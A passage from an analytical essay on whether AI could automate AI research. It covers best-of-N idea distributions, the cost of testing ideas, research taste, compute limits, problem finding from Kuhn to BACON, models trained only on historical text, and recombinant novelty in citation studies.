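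We could test whether the most valuable ideas are the hardest to think of by counting how many groups independently found each idea. If so, the valuable ideas should have fewer discoverers than minor ones. Historians would have to search just as thoroughly for rediscoveries of the minor ideas, since people have far more reason to investigate who first thought of the transformer.

Another measure of an idea's difficulty is how long it was available before anyone used it, counting from when the last necessary part appeared. The transformer used layer normalisation, which came out in July 2016, less than a year before the transformer. If layer normalisation was necessary, the idea for the transformer did not go unused for long. A long delay would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the idea was difficult or that few people were looking.

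A more direct test would use a language model trained only on text from before an idea appeared. Researchers could ask it thousands of times how to improve the translation systems of 2016, then compare how often it proposed removing recurrence with how often it proposed ideas from the same period that turned out to matter less. If no later text had leaked into the training data, hindsight couldn't affect the model's proposals, and the test would measure how hard the ideas are for AI, rather than people, to think of. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model trained only on older text might also be weaker than current ones.

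## Can many cheap attempts replace good judgement?

If an idea's value has little to do with how hard it is to think of, a researcher who usually has ordinary ideas could still find some of the best ones by generating many. AI systems can certainly generate many ideas. How much this helps depends on how quickly the best idea found improves with more attempts, and on how much work it takes to identify it.

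### The best of N draws

Treat each attempt as an independent draw from one distribution of values. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a general result about the best of N such draws. When N is large, the chance that the next draw will beat the best one so far is about 1/N, apart from some random variation, whatever the distribution. So the best value lies near the level that one draw in N exceeds. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m, that level satisfies

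(m / x)^α = 1/N, so x = m × N^(1/α)

The same reasoning gives ln N for an exponential distribution and about √(2 ln N) for a normal one. The last column of the table compares 10,000 draws with 100.

| Distribution of value | The best grows roughly as | Gain from 100 to 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (distance above the average) | √(2 ln N) | 1.5 times |
| Exponential | ln N | 1.9 times |
| Log-normal, standard deviation of the logarithm 1.54 | e^(1.54 √(2 ln N)) | 8 times |
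| Pareto, α = 2 | N^(1/2) | 10 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | N^(1/1.5) | 21.5 times |

The log-normal distribution in the table gives the top 1% of ideas the same share of the value as the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. The choice between them still matters here, because the best of 10,000 draws lies far out in the tail, where the two distributions differ.

These gains determine how far extra attempts can make up for lower quality. Suppose people make 100 attempts and an AI makes 10,000. At α = 1.5, the AI's best idea will typically match the people's best even if its ideas are worth only about a twentieth as much on average. Under an exponential distribution, its ideas would have to be about half as good as theirs.

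This assumes that the AI's ideas are worse by the same factor throughout. But the second step of the argument suggests that AI rarely or never produces ideas in the far tail, which would be a more serious problem. If α were 3 for the AI and 1.5 for people, the AI would need 10,000 attempts to do about as well as people do with 100. If there were a ceiling on the value of the AI's ideas, no number of attempts would get past it.

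The table also counts only the best idea. When developers can use many improvements together and the ideas don't overlap, the lesser ideas add value too, so 10,000 ideas are worth, on average, about 100 times as much as 100 ideas.

### Two theories of growth

In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum built a theory of economic growth on this mathematics. As Charles Jones restates it, researchers draw ideas from a distribution and the economy uses the best one found so far. If the distribution is Pareto, productivity's growth rate is the growth rate of the total number of draws divided by α. At α = 1.5, the number of draws has to grow by 3% a year for productivity to grow by 2%. Steady growth in Kortum's theory needs a heavy tail, because under an exponential distribution the same growth in draws adds a fixed amount to productivity each year, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

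Charles Jones shows that combining ideas can have the same effect. If a recipe can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n recipes, or about 1,000 with ten ingredients and a million with 20. If each recipe's quality is a draw from an exponential distribution, the best of N recipes improves as ln N, so the best of 2^n improves roughly in proportion to n. Steady percentage growth in the number of ingredients then gives steady growth in productivity, without a heavy tail. This can hold even if most recipes are useless. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream" when Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar.

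The two theories differ on how many valuable new ideas steady growth requires. In Kortum's, a constant number each year is enough, because each idea improves productivity by a percentage. In Charles Jones's, the improvements are smaller, so the number has to keep rising. Jones reports that yearly counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially. This is fairly weak evidence for his theory, since people may also file more patents and publish more papers because their careers depend on it.

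The theories imply different advantages for AI. If the tail is heavy, making more attempts of the same kind is enough. If it is thin, a hundred times as many attempts makes the best idea less than twice as good, and AI would benefit more from knowing more ingredients, as a model trained on much of the scientific literature does. But 40 ingredients make about a trillion recipes, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) object in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* that Charles Jones's theory depends on researchers evaluating all of them.

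### Repeated attempts

An attempt that repeats an earlier one isn't a new draw. If one in 20 of the AI's attempts is distinct, its 10,000 attempts count as 500. At α = 1.5, its advantage over 100 distinct attempts falls from 21.5 times to about 2.9 times.

The one-in-20 figure is only an illustration, but language models do tend to repeat themselves. People also repeat one another, as the near misses around the transformer show, so the human figure of 100 should probably be lower too.

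Later attempts are also more likely to repeat earlier ideas, because the obvious ideas come up first. Charles Jones's full model allows for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ. If the number of distinct ideas followed the same rule with λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts would give ten times as many distinct ideas, and the best idea would improve by a factor of 4.6.

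### Choosing what to test

Even if all 10,000 ideas are distinct, someone has to find out which are good. A language model can write an idea in seconds, but testing it properly may require training a large model.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 ideas are good, and a company can run only 100 tests, which are always accurate. If the company picks ideas at random, it will find one good idea on average. It would also average one if it had only 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, so having the other 9,000 doesn't help.

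A human or AI judge could approve or reject each idea before testing. If the judge is right 90% of the time about good and bad ideas alike, it approves 90 of the 100 good ideas and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only about 8% of the approved ideas are good.

| Judge's accuracy | Ideas approved | Share of approved ideas that are good | Good ideas found in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5,000 | 1% | 1 |
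| 80% | 2,060 | 4% | 4 |
| 90% | 1,080 | 8% | 8 |
| 99% | 198 | 50% | 50 |

With 90% accuracy, about 930 ideas are enough to fill all 100 tests, and adding more ideas would not raise the number of discoveries above eight. Raising the accuracy to 99% would multiply the number of discoveries by six.

Many attempts can help with judging too. If two judges with 90% accuracy make independent mistakes and the company tests only ideas that both approve, 45% of its tests will succeed. That is almost as good as one judge with 99% accuracy. However, two copies of the same model would probably share many of their mistakes.

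A judge that scores ideas can make better use of a large supply than one that only approves or rejects them, because the company can raise its standard as the supply grows. Suppose values follow the log-normal distribution above and the company tests the 100 ideas with the highest scores. The next table shows how much better the best tested idea typically is when the company chooses those 100 from 10,000 ideas than when it has only 100 ideas and tests them all.

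| Correlation between the score and the logarithm of value | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | About 5 times |
| 0.8 | About 7 times |
| 1 | 8 times |

A mediocre judge therefore gets a good part of the benefit, as long as the company can run 100 reliable tests. If it can run only one, a perfect judge's pick will typically be worth nearly 20 times as much as the pick of a judge with a correlation of 0.5. Many attempts can make up for weak judgement in work such as speeding up a kernel, where each test is quick and uses little computation. They help much less when a company must commit most of its computation to one training run.

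### Searching in order

Agrawal and colleagues model this choice as a search down a ranked list. A predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success. The researcher tests the most promising candidate first and continues down the list until one succeeds or the expected value of the next test is less than its cost.

Suppose a test costs 1% of the value of a success, and about five of 1,000 candidates would work. If the researcher can't tell them apart, each has a 0.5% chance, so no test is worth its cost. If a predictive model picks out 50 candidates with a 4% chance each, all 50 are worth testing, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. A more accurate model might pick out five with a 40% chance each. That raises the chance of success to 92% and, if testing stops at the first success, cuts the average number of tests from about 22 to about two.

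Better prediction can therefore raise or lower the number of tests worth running. Agrawal and colleagues warn that companies may miss much of the benefit of AI's predictions unless they also invest heavily in testing capacity.

The best order for testing ideas changes when successes differ in value. Agrawal and colleagues use a 1979 result by the economist Martin Weitzman. If two candidates have the same expected value and cost, the researcher should first test the one with the lower chance of success and the higher payoff. If it succeeds, the search can end, whereas after a smaller success the larger payoff would still be worth pursuing. A judge that predicts only whether an idea will work, and not how much it would be worth, could rank the most important ideas near the bottom.

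A test can also be worth running because its result will improve predictions about other candidates. In one extension of the model, the researcher tests an unlikely candidate for this reason. A system that runs many experiments could improve its own judgement in this way, provided it learns from the failures.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, apply the idea of search to four stages of research: finding a question, finding an idea, designing a test and carrying it out. They argue that judgement matters early because it narrows an enormous number of combinations to those that deserve attention, and they quote the mathematician Jacques Hadamard: "Invention is discernment, choice." They multiply the productivity of the four stages. For example, if a project had an even chance of getting through each stage, it would succeed one time in 16, and perfecting any one stage would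 raise that only to one in eight. They also expect human judgement to remain hard to replace for about ten years, but their model assumes this, so it can't be evidence for it.

### Taste as a number

On this view, research taste is largely the accuracy of the judge. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI could automate and speed up AI research, treats taste and coding as separate skills. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste gives it more progress from each one. The model first estimates when AI could do all of a company's coding, and then how long AI would need to match the taste of the best human researcher. In the model, further coding improvements matter less and less because the company runs short of computation for experiments. The group bases only some of the model's settings on data and calls the rest intuitive guesses.

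An undated draft, *Pseudocode for the model*, shows how to include taste in the best-of-N calculation. It draws the values of 10,000 experiments from a log-normal distribution. A team with taste T looks at T of these experiments at random and runs the one with the largest gain for the time it takes. If the experiments take equally long and their values follow the log-normal distribution used above, a team with taste 10 will typically choose an experiment worth about ten times as much as a random one, and a team with taste 100 will choose one worth about 44 times as much. A team without taste could find the same experiment by running all ten, or all 100, so taste is worth more when each experiment takes more time and compute.

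METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines taste and software engineering into one ability. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, intends the model to estimate when AI could take over research, not how fast progress would be afterwards. But if taste is a separate ability that improves more slowly than engineering, as the argument's second step implies, the model's estimate will be too early.

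In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests that an AI with good research taste could do research that improves its taste, which would speed up the next round of research. He guesses that the very best researchers have about ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains and experience are nearly the same. He infers that human taste is nowhere near a limit, and that a somewhat different mind could have far more of it.

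Whether this speeds up depends on how much harder each round is than the last. Suppose the first doubling of taste takes a year and lets the AI do research twice as fast. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research, it takes nine months, and later doublings keep getting quicker until something else limits them. If the next doubling needs three times as much, it takes 18 months, and progress slows down. The AI Futures Model includes the same two opposing effects, improving taste and ideas that get harder to find.

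Kokotajlo's evidence about people is open to question. Researchers' results vary enormously, but in Sinatra and colleagues' model, a lasting personal factor accounts for only about 18% of the variation between physicists' papers. If the same is true of AI researchers, the gap in taste between the best and the very good may be much smaller than tenfold, and there is less reason to think small changes to a mind could improve taste that much.

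A reply to his post suggests a practical way to train taste. Developers could have an AI predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, and correct it against what happened. No human researcher could get that much practice. Developers would still need computation to run the experiments, unless enough past results were available, and an AI that predicted results well might still be bad at judging which ones would matter. Experiments are needed to find out how well current models make such predictions.

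### The shortage of computation

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The computing power available for experiments would keep growing only at its recent rate.

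The researchers estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, but they were very uncertain. Most thought the main limit would be the time needed to run experiments. One said that experiments were already delayed by a lack of computing power, so more thinking would not speed up progress enormously.

They disagreed about how much better judgement would help. Two thought better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by only about 10 to 15%, while two others expected that part to go at least twice as fast, and possibly four or five times as fast. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought the value of experiments probably followed a power law, in which case the company might run more of the most valuable ones. All five interviewees came from the interviewers'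 own networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

Small experiments offer a way around the shortage. Much of what they require is people's time to write code, so AI could let researchers run far more of them. But an idea whose benefit grows with scale can fail a small test. One researcher said that RLHF might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

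In the earlier example, suppose the company replaces its 100 full tests with 10,000 small ones, each costing a hundredth as much. It can then test every idea without a judge. If 20 of the 100 good ideas work only at large scale, it will find the other 80, whereas it found one when it chose full tests at random. But if those 20 are the most valuable, at α = 1.5 it will miss nearly 60% of the value of the good ideas. Testing each idea at several sizes and extrapolating, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer, could recover some of the 20. But this would cost more per idea, so the company would again have to choose which ideas to test.

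## Can AI find new problems as well as solve given ones?

The calculations about many attempts start with a question that somebody has already set, such as how to speed up a kernel, but researchers also have to choose their questions. Problem finding means noticing and formulating a question that nobody has set. It is a good candidate for the separate ability in the argument's second step, because almost every test of AI supplies the question.

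### Normal and revolutionary science

The historian Thomas Kuhn distinguished two kinds of research in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, a framework of theories, methods and worked examples. They use it to judge which questions make sense and what an answer would look like. Kuhn compared their work to solving puzzles. They assume a solution exists, and if they can't find it, they blame themselves rather than the paradigm.

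Some results, which Kuhn called anomalies, don't fit the framework. Researchers usually set them aside or explain them within it later. If serious anomalies persist, some researchers lose confidence in the framework and try alternatives. In a scientific revolution, most of the field moves to a new framework, which changes the questions researchers ask as well as the answers.

It can be very hard to tell which anomalies matter. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the spot. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly too fast, and he again suggested that unseen matter was the cause. Astronomers looked for another planet for decades, but it doesn't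 exist. Newton's theory was at fault, and in 1915 general relativity explained the discrepancy of about 43 seconds of arc per century. Nothing in the measurements of 1859 showed that Mercury's anomaly, unlike that of Uranus, needed a new theory.

Nobody would have noticed such a small error without very precise predictions. An AI that did only normal science could therefore help start a revolution by finding anomalies, though someone would then have to take the right ones seriously.

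The main ideas in AI don't fit neatly into Kuhn's division between normal science and revolutions. The transformer team kept the goal of earlier translation research and still measured results by BLEU score, but replaced the network, which looks like very successful normal science. The move from building a separate system for each language task to adapting one pretrained model was closer to a revolution, because it changed what people in the field worked on. An AI might therefore contribute a great deal to AI research without starting a revolution in Kuhn's sense.

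### The art students

Kuhn was describing whole fields. For individuals, the best-known evidence that problem finding is a distinct skill comes from the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago in the 1960s. Each student chose from 27 objects on one table, arranged his choices on another and drew a still life.

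The instructions didn't say what would make a drawing good, so each student had to set his own problem. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi recorded how many objects he handled before he began, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. While he drew, they noted how late the final composition appeared and whether he changed the arrangement or started again. A panel of artists and critics then rated the drawings. Students who explored more at the start tended to make drawings the panel rated more original, but exploration was less strongly linked to ratings of craftsmanship.

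About seven years later, the problem-finding scores had a correlation of roughly 0.3 with the men's success as artists. A follow-up in midlife found a somewhat weaker link. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in success, and with 31 people the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.6. The study is therefore only weak evidence that problem finding predicts artistic success.

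It is also unclear what the score measured, because handling more objects and settling on a composition later could reflect patience or interest in the task as much as a special ability. If problem finding mostly requires exploring for longer before committing, developers could simply instruct an AI agent to do that.

### Simon and BACON

Csikszentmihalyi believed that finding a problem and solving one are different processes. Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and one of the founders of AI, disagreed with him in a 1988 debate in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. Simon argued that solving a problem is a search through possible steps, guided by rules of thumb, and that finding a problem is the same kind of search through possible questions, with rules of thumb for what is surprising or worth explaining. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon's programs started from problems that people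 had already recognised and cared about, so they reproduced only the last part of a discovery.

The programs in dispute included BACON, a series that Simon, Pat Langley and Gary Bradshaw developed from the late 1970s. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes it as a heuristic search for simple numerical laws. Its basic rules were roughly these:

1. If a quantity has the same value in every case, report a law.
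2. If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
3. If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit it, P. The table shows the rules applied to modern figures, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
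| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program calculates D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The program needed only three new columns to reach this result, which is Kepler's third law. Kepler had looked for a link between distance and period, on and off, for more than 20 years.

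But people had chosen distance and time as the two columns, left out everything else about the planets and supplied accurate values. In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave similar numbers to 14 students without telling them what the numbers measured, and four found the law. Simon took such results as evidence that discovery needs only ordinary thinking, but they are at least as good evidence that choosing the two columns had already removed most of the difficulty.

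Simon's group had a partial answer. A later version of BACON received only the names of some batteries and wires and the current that each combination produced. It assigned each battery and wire a number that made the currents follow a simple law, in effect introducing voltage and resistance. Another program, KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described in 1988, modelled Hans Krebs's discovery of how the liver makes urea. It compared experimental results with predictions, and when a result was surprising, its next goal was to explain it. This is a kind of problem finding, though the programmers had supplied the substances, the possible experiments and the rules for deciding which results were surprising.

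Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, also from the 1970s, had a similar limit. Djajadikerta reports in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that it combined and varied simple ideas and apparently rediscovered prime numbers, but that many of its discoveries were implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program. AI Feynman, a more recent program, looks for the simplest equation that fits a set of data. It recovered all 100 equations in a test where earlier software found 71, but it still needs people to select the variables.

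Djajadikerta's best example of the downside of this is William Farr's study of cholera in London. Farr believed that bad air caused the disease, and in the epidemic of 1849 he found that deaths fell sharply with height above the Thames. The pattern was real, because low districts were nearer the contaminated river. An AI trained on his records could have predicted deaths very well without suggesting a germ in the water, which wasn't among the variables. In the next epidemic, John Snow escaped Farr's framework by comparing households by the company that supplied their water. This didn't require a microscope, and anyone studying the same city could have thought of it. A language model can at least propose collecting data on a new variable, which BACON couldn't.

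### Good students and Einsteins

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf argues from his own career that current models lack the habit of asking such questions. He was a top student who could predict what his teachers would ask, and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who could invent almost nothing that wasn't already in a book. He concludes that Newton and Einstein were not scaled-up good students, so higher exam scores won't turn a model into one of them. He thinks paradigm shifts come once or twice a year and account for most of a century's progress.

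One of Wolf's examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using to edit genes. He writes that biologists had regarded it as an immune system for 25 years before anyone saw the wider use. But biologists first noticed the repeated DNA in 1987 and didn't show that it worked as an immune defence until 2007, five years before the proposal. The example looks more like a quick response to a new finding than a long failure to question received knowledge.

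Wolf also discusses AlphaGo's move 37, a surprising and very strong move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. He considers it a good student's answer to a question defined by the rules of Go, and says an Einstein-level breakthrough would be more like inventing Go. He expected AI to produce admirably elegant proofs soon, and said they wouldn't change his mind. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports a similar view from Demis Hassabis, who says solving a conjecture is not enough and AI would have to come up with groundbreaking ones.

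Part of the essay is out of date. Wolf wrote that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The result doesn't contradict Wolf's main point, because a human, Paul Erdős, had posed the problem.

A better reply is that inventing Go is the wrong standard for automating AI research. Most human researchers never do anything comparable, and the inventors of the transformer probably wouldn't meet that standard either. The open question is whether AI can find problems as well as current researchers do, and Wolf's essay has no evidence on that.

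Problem finding may also depend less on rare individuals than Wolf suggests. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, points out that nobody planned discoveries such as penicillin, and credits them to a system in which thousands of researchers follow their own curiosity. This suggests that variety among researchers matters, and many copies of one model might supply much less of it, especially if training pushes models toward conventional ideas. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers in which research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research did, apparently because AI works best where data are plentiful. People chose those topics, though, so the figure is only indirect evidence about what an AI would choose.

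### Training a model on the past

Hassabis has proposed a more direct test, which is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). He presented the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and said that success would amount to artificial general intelligence. Wolf had already suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it couldn't know about, and Jeannot proposes a version with a 1905 cutoff and special relativity as the target.

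The cutoff year matters a lot. Einstein published the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A library that runs to 1911 therefore contains the problem and the beginning of the answer. A model that completed general relativity from that library would have done something extraordinary, but it would mostly have solved a problem it was given.

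The 1905 version has a different difficulty. Hendrik Lorentz had already published much of the mathematics, but his theory assumed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. Djajadikerta notes that Lorentz's theory and Einstein's at first explained the known data about equally well. A model would have to drop the ether because the theory was simpler without it, and scoring the model on how well it fits the data would not reward that choice.

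Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction of their consequences. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could plausibly do the deduction but is structurally incapable of the jump. He argues that there were too few observations for anyone to infer general relativity as a pattern in the data. This is a historical argument, not an experiment, and it leaves out some of what Einstein had to go on. The new theory had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak, and Einstein wanted its laws to take the same form for every observer. Simon would have described looking for a theory that meets these conditions as a search.

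Several groups have now trained models on old text alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces a Polish example. It also lists Ranke-4B, which has 4 billion adjustable values and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion and was trained on English text from before 1913. The nearest attempt at Hassabis's test is Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla gave the model puzzling observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about an elevator that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light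 quanta, but it usually failed and imitated the language of old physics books.

Even the successful answer is hard to credit to the model. Hla had chosen the observations, which was part of the original achievement. Only someone who already knows about light quanta could pick that answer out from the failures. Books from before 1900 also discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the model may have been repeating an old idea.

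The failures don't prove much either, because these models are weak. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion adjustable values, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they call it the largest model of its kind they know of, but their next goal was to match GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Relying on printed sources also makes training harder. Training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Given examples of computer programs, talkie could write some new ones, but only single lines or small changes to the examples. The researchers name rediscovering later inventions as an aim but report no result.

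### Leaks and hints

Talkie also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues filtered its training text for anachronisms. Modern facts can get through in books that carry the wrong date or include a modern editor's introduction and footnotes. The most accurate scanning software is a modern AI model, which sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcription. Levine and colleagues also used two current Claude models to help teach talkie to hold a conversation, which is another possible source of leaks.

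*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests TypewriterLM and similar models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models predict these descriptions less well from around their cutoff dates onward, as expected if no later text leaked into their training data. The paper warns that this result can't rule out leaks. A model's failure to answer questions about later events also proves little unless it can answer questions about earlier ones.

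An easier approach is to ask a current model to pretend it is 1911, but according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Researchers can also disguise the discovery, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do in *AInstein* by turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms.

Even with the names changed, a model might pass Hassabis's test only by recognising the answer, at least in the most famous cases. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters three historical and two invented pairs of rival explanations, and asked it to pick the one in each pair that reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with every name changed, where guessing would give 50%. But it was always right about relativity, even with the names changed, because the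 algebra still identified the theory. Without relativity, its accuracy on the renamed pairs was 35%.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover findings from recent machine learning papers rather than famous discoveries. The agents did no better on papers from before their knowledge cutoffs than on later ones of similar difficulty, so memory probably didn't help much, though the samples were small. The agents are given the research question, so the test doesn't measure whether they can find new problems.

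*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI invented worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether it can find simple theories of them. This would remove the problem of leaks. If AI succeeded there but found nothing comparable in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test, for people as well as AI.

One experiment already comes close to this. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated solar systems, ten million of them by Djajadikerta's account. It predicted orbits accurately, but when they looked for the law of gravity behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each set of planets. The training rewarded only accurate prediction, which the network could achieve without learning the true law. BACON found a true law in a handful of numbers because its designers had built in a preference for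 simple formulas.

### Questions posed by AI

Programs posed mathematical conjectures long before language models. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed limits on the properties of graphs (networks of points and lines), and mathematicians published papers that proved or refuted them. In later versions, a conjecture had to hold for every graph in the program's collection and give a tighter limit than all earlier conjectures for at least one graph. This is a workable rule for deciding which questions are interesting, of the sort Simon had in mind, but Fajtlowicz chose the graph properties himself.

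Language models can search a whole scientific literature for problems, though ideas there can rarely be checked by proof. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that looks for research problems and proposes hypotheses about them. Of its 103 hypotheses, 40 (39%) matched papers published after January 1, 2026, a date chosen to fall after the model's training. Some leakage is still possible, because a 2026 paper may have had an earlier preprint in the training data, and the model that judged the matches may have known the later papers.

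The 39% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A vague hypothesis will match many papers, and a field with thousands of new papers a year will cover most of the obvious next steps. If working researchers had written hypotheses on the same date, and these were judged in the same way, the 39% would mean much more if theirs matched 20% of the time rather than 60%.

Matching an AI's questions to those researchers ask soon afterwards rewards questions that other people were about to ask. A match is evidence that the AI can find problems at the level of normal science, and finding enough such problems would be valuable to an AI company. But the test would count many of the questions Wolf cares about as failures. For example, Einstein asked in 1907 how relativity applies to gravity and acceleration, and few other physicists took up the question until about 1912.

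*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes a standard procedure for judging AI's questions against later science, with a pilot in astronomy. It is modeled on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that gave coding research a shared measure of progress. If the procedure catches on, developers could train models to score well on it, and posing questions would become a well-specified task. The models would then learn whatever the score rewards. Judging questions against 20 years of later science would allow time for unusual ones to prove valuable, but it requires a model trained on nothing from the past 20 years, and such models are still far behind the best ones.

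## Do breakthroughs come from unusual combinations of known ideas?

Researchers sometimes find a good question by combining two subjects that other people study separately. This is an example of recombinant novelty, which comes from joining existing ideas that people rarely join. If recombinant novelty explained most breakthroughs, the second step of the argument would look weaker, because a language model is trained on text from far more fields than any person has read about and should be well placed to combine them.

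### Pairs of ideas

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model from the economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) in which each new idea combines two old ones. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. Edison paired thousands of materials with the rest of his bulb to find one that worked.

With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten ideas make 45 and 1,000 ideas make 499,500. Suppose one pair in 1,000 yields a useful new idea, and a field with 1,000 ideas can test 100,000 pairs a year. After a year it has 100 new ideas. But these form 104,950 new pairs with the old ideas and with one another, so the field has more untested pairs than it started with.

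Weitzman concluded that growth is limited mainly by people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than by their capacity to generate them. An AI that only proposed combinations would mostly add to the supply of undeveloped ideas.

Most combinations fail, and unfamiliar ones seem to fail more often. In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) studied patents, which the patent office files under technical subclasses. He measured how often earlier inventors had combined the same subclasses, and he used later citations to measure each patent's usefulness. Inventions from unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, which leaves room for both failures and breakthroughs.

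Unfamiliar combinations of ideas can be worse on average and still produce more breakthroughs if their quality varies more. Suppose familiar combinations have an average quality score of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, unfamiliar ones average 9 with a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a bell curve. About 4 in 10,000 familiar combinations would score above 20, compared with 30 in 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A researcher who needs the next project to succeed should still choose a familiar combination, but an AI company that can test thousands cheaply and keep only the best should prefer unfamiliar ones.

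### Journal pairs

The best-known study of combinations in science is by Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, who analysed 17.9 million papers from all fields. They used journals as a stand-in for areas of knowledge and measured how unusual it was for a paper to cite two particular journals together. The method has four steps:

1. Take every pair of references in a paper and note which two journals they come from.
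2. Count how often each pair of journals appears across all papers published that year.
3. Shuffle the citations at random, so that each paper still gives and receives as many as before, and count the pairs again. Repeat this to find how much the counts vary by chance.
4. Give each pair of journals a score:

z = (real count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

The shuffling is necessary because two large journals often appear together by chance. A positive score means that a pair appears more often than chance would produce, and a negative score means that it appears less often. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* but −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

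A paper with 30 references has 435 pairs of references, so Uzzi and colleagues reduced each paper to two numbers. The median score measures how conventional the paper is overall. The tenth-percentile score, which a tenth of the paper's pairs fall below, measures how unusual its rarer pairs are. They classed a paper as conventional if its median was in the upper half of all papers and as novel if its tenth percentile was below zero, so a paper could be both.

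The table shows the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits, meaning they ranked in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication.

| | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

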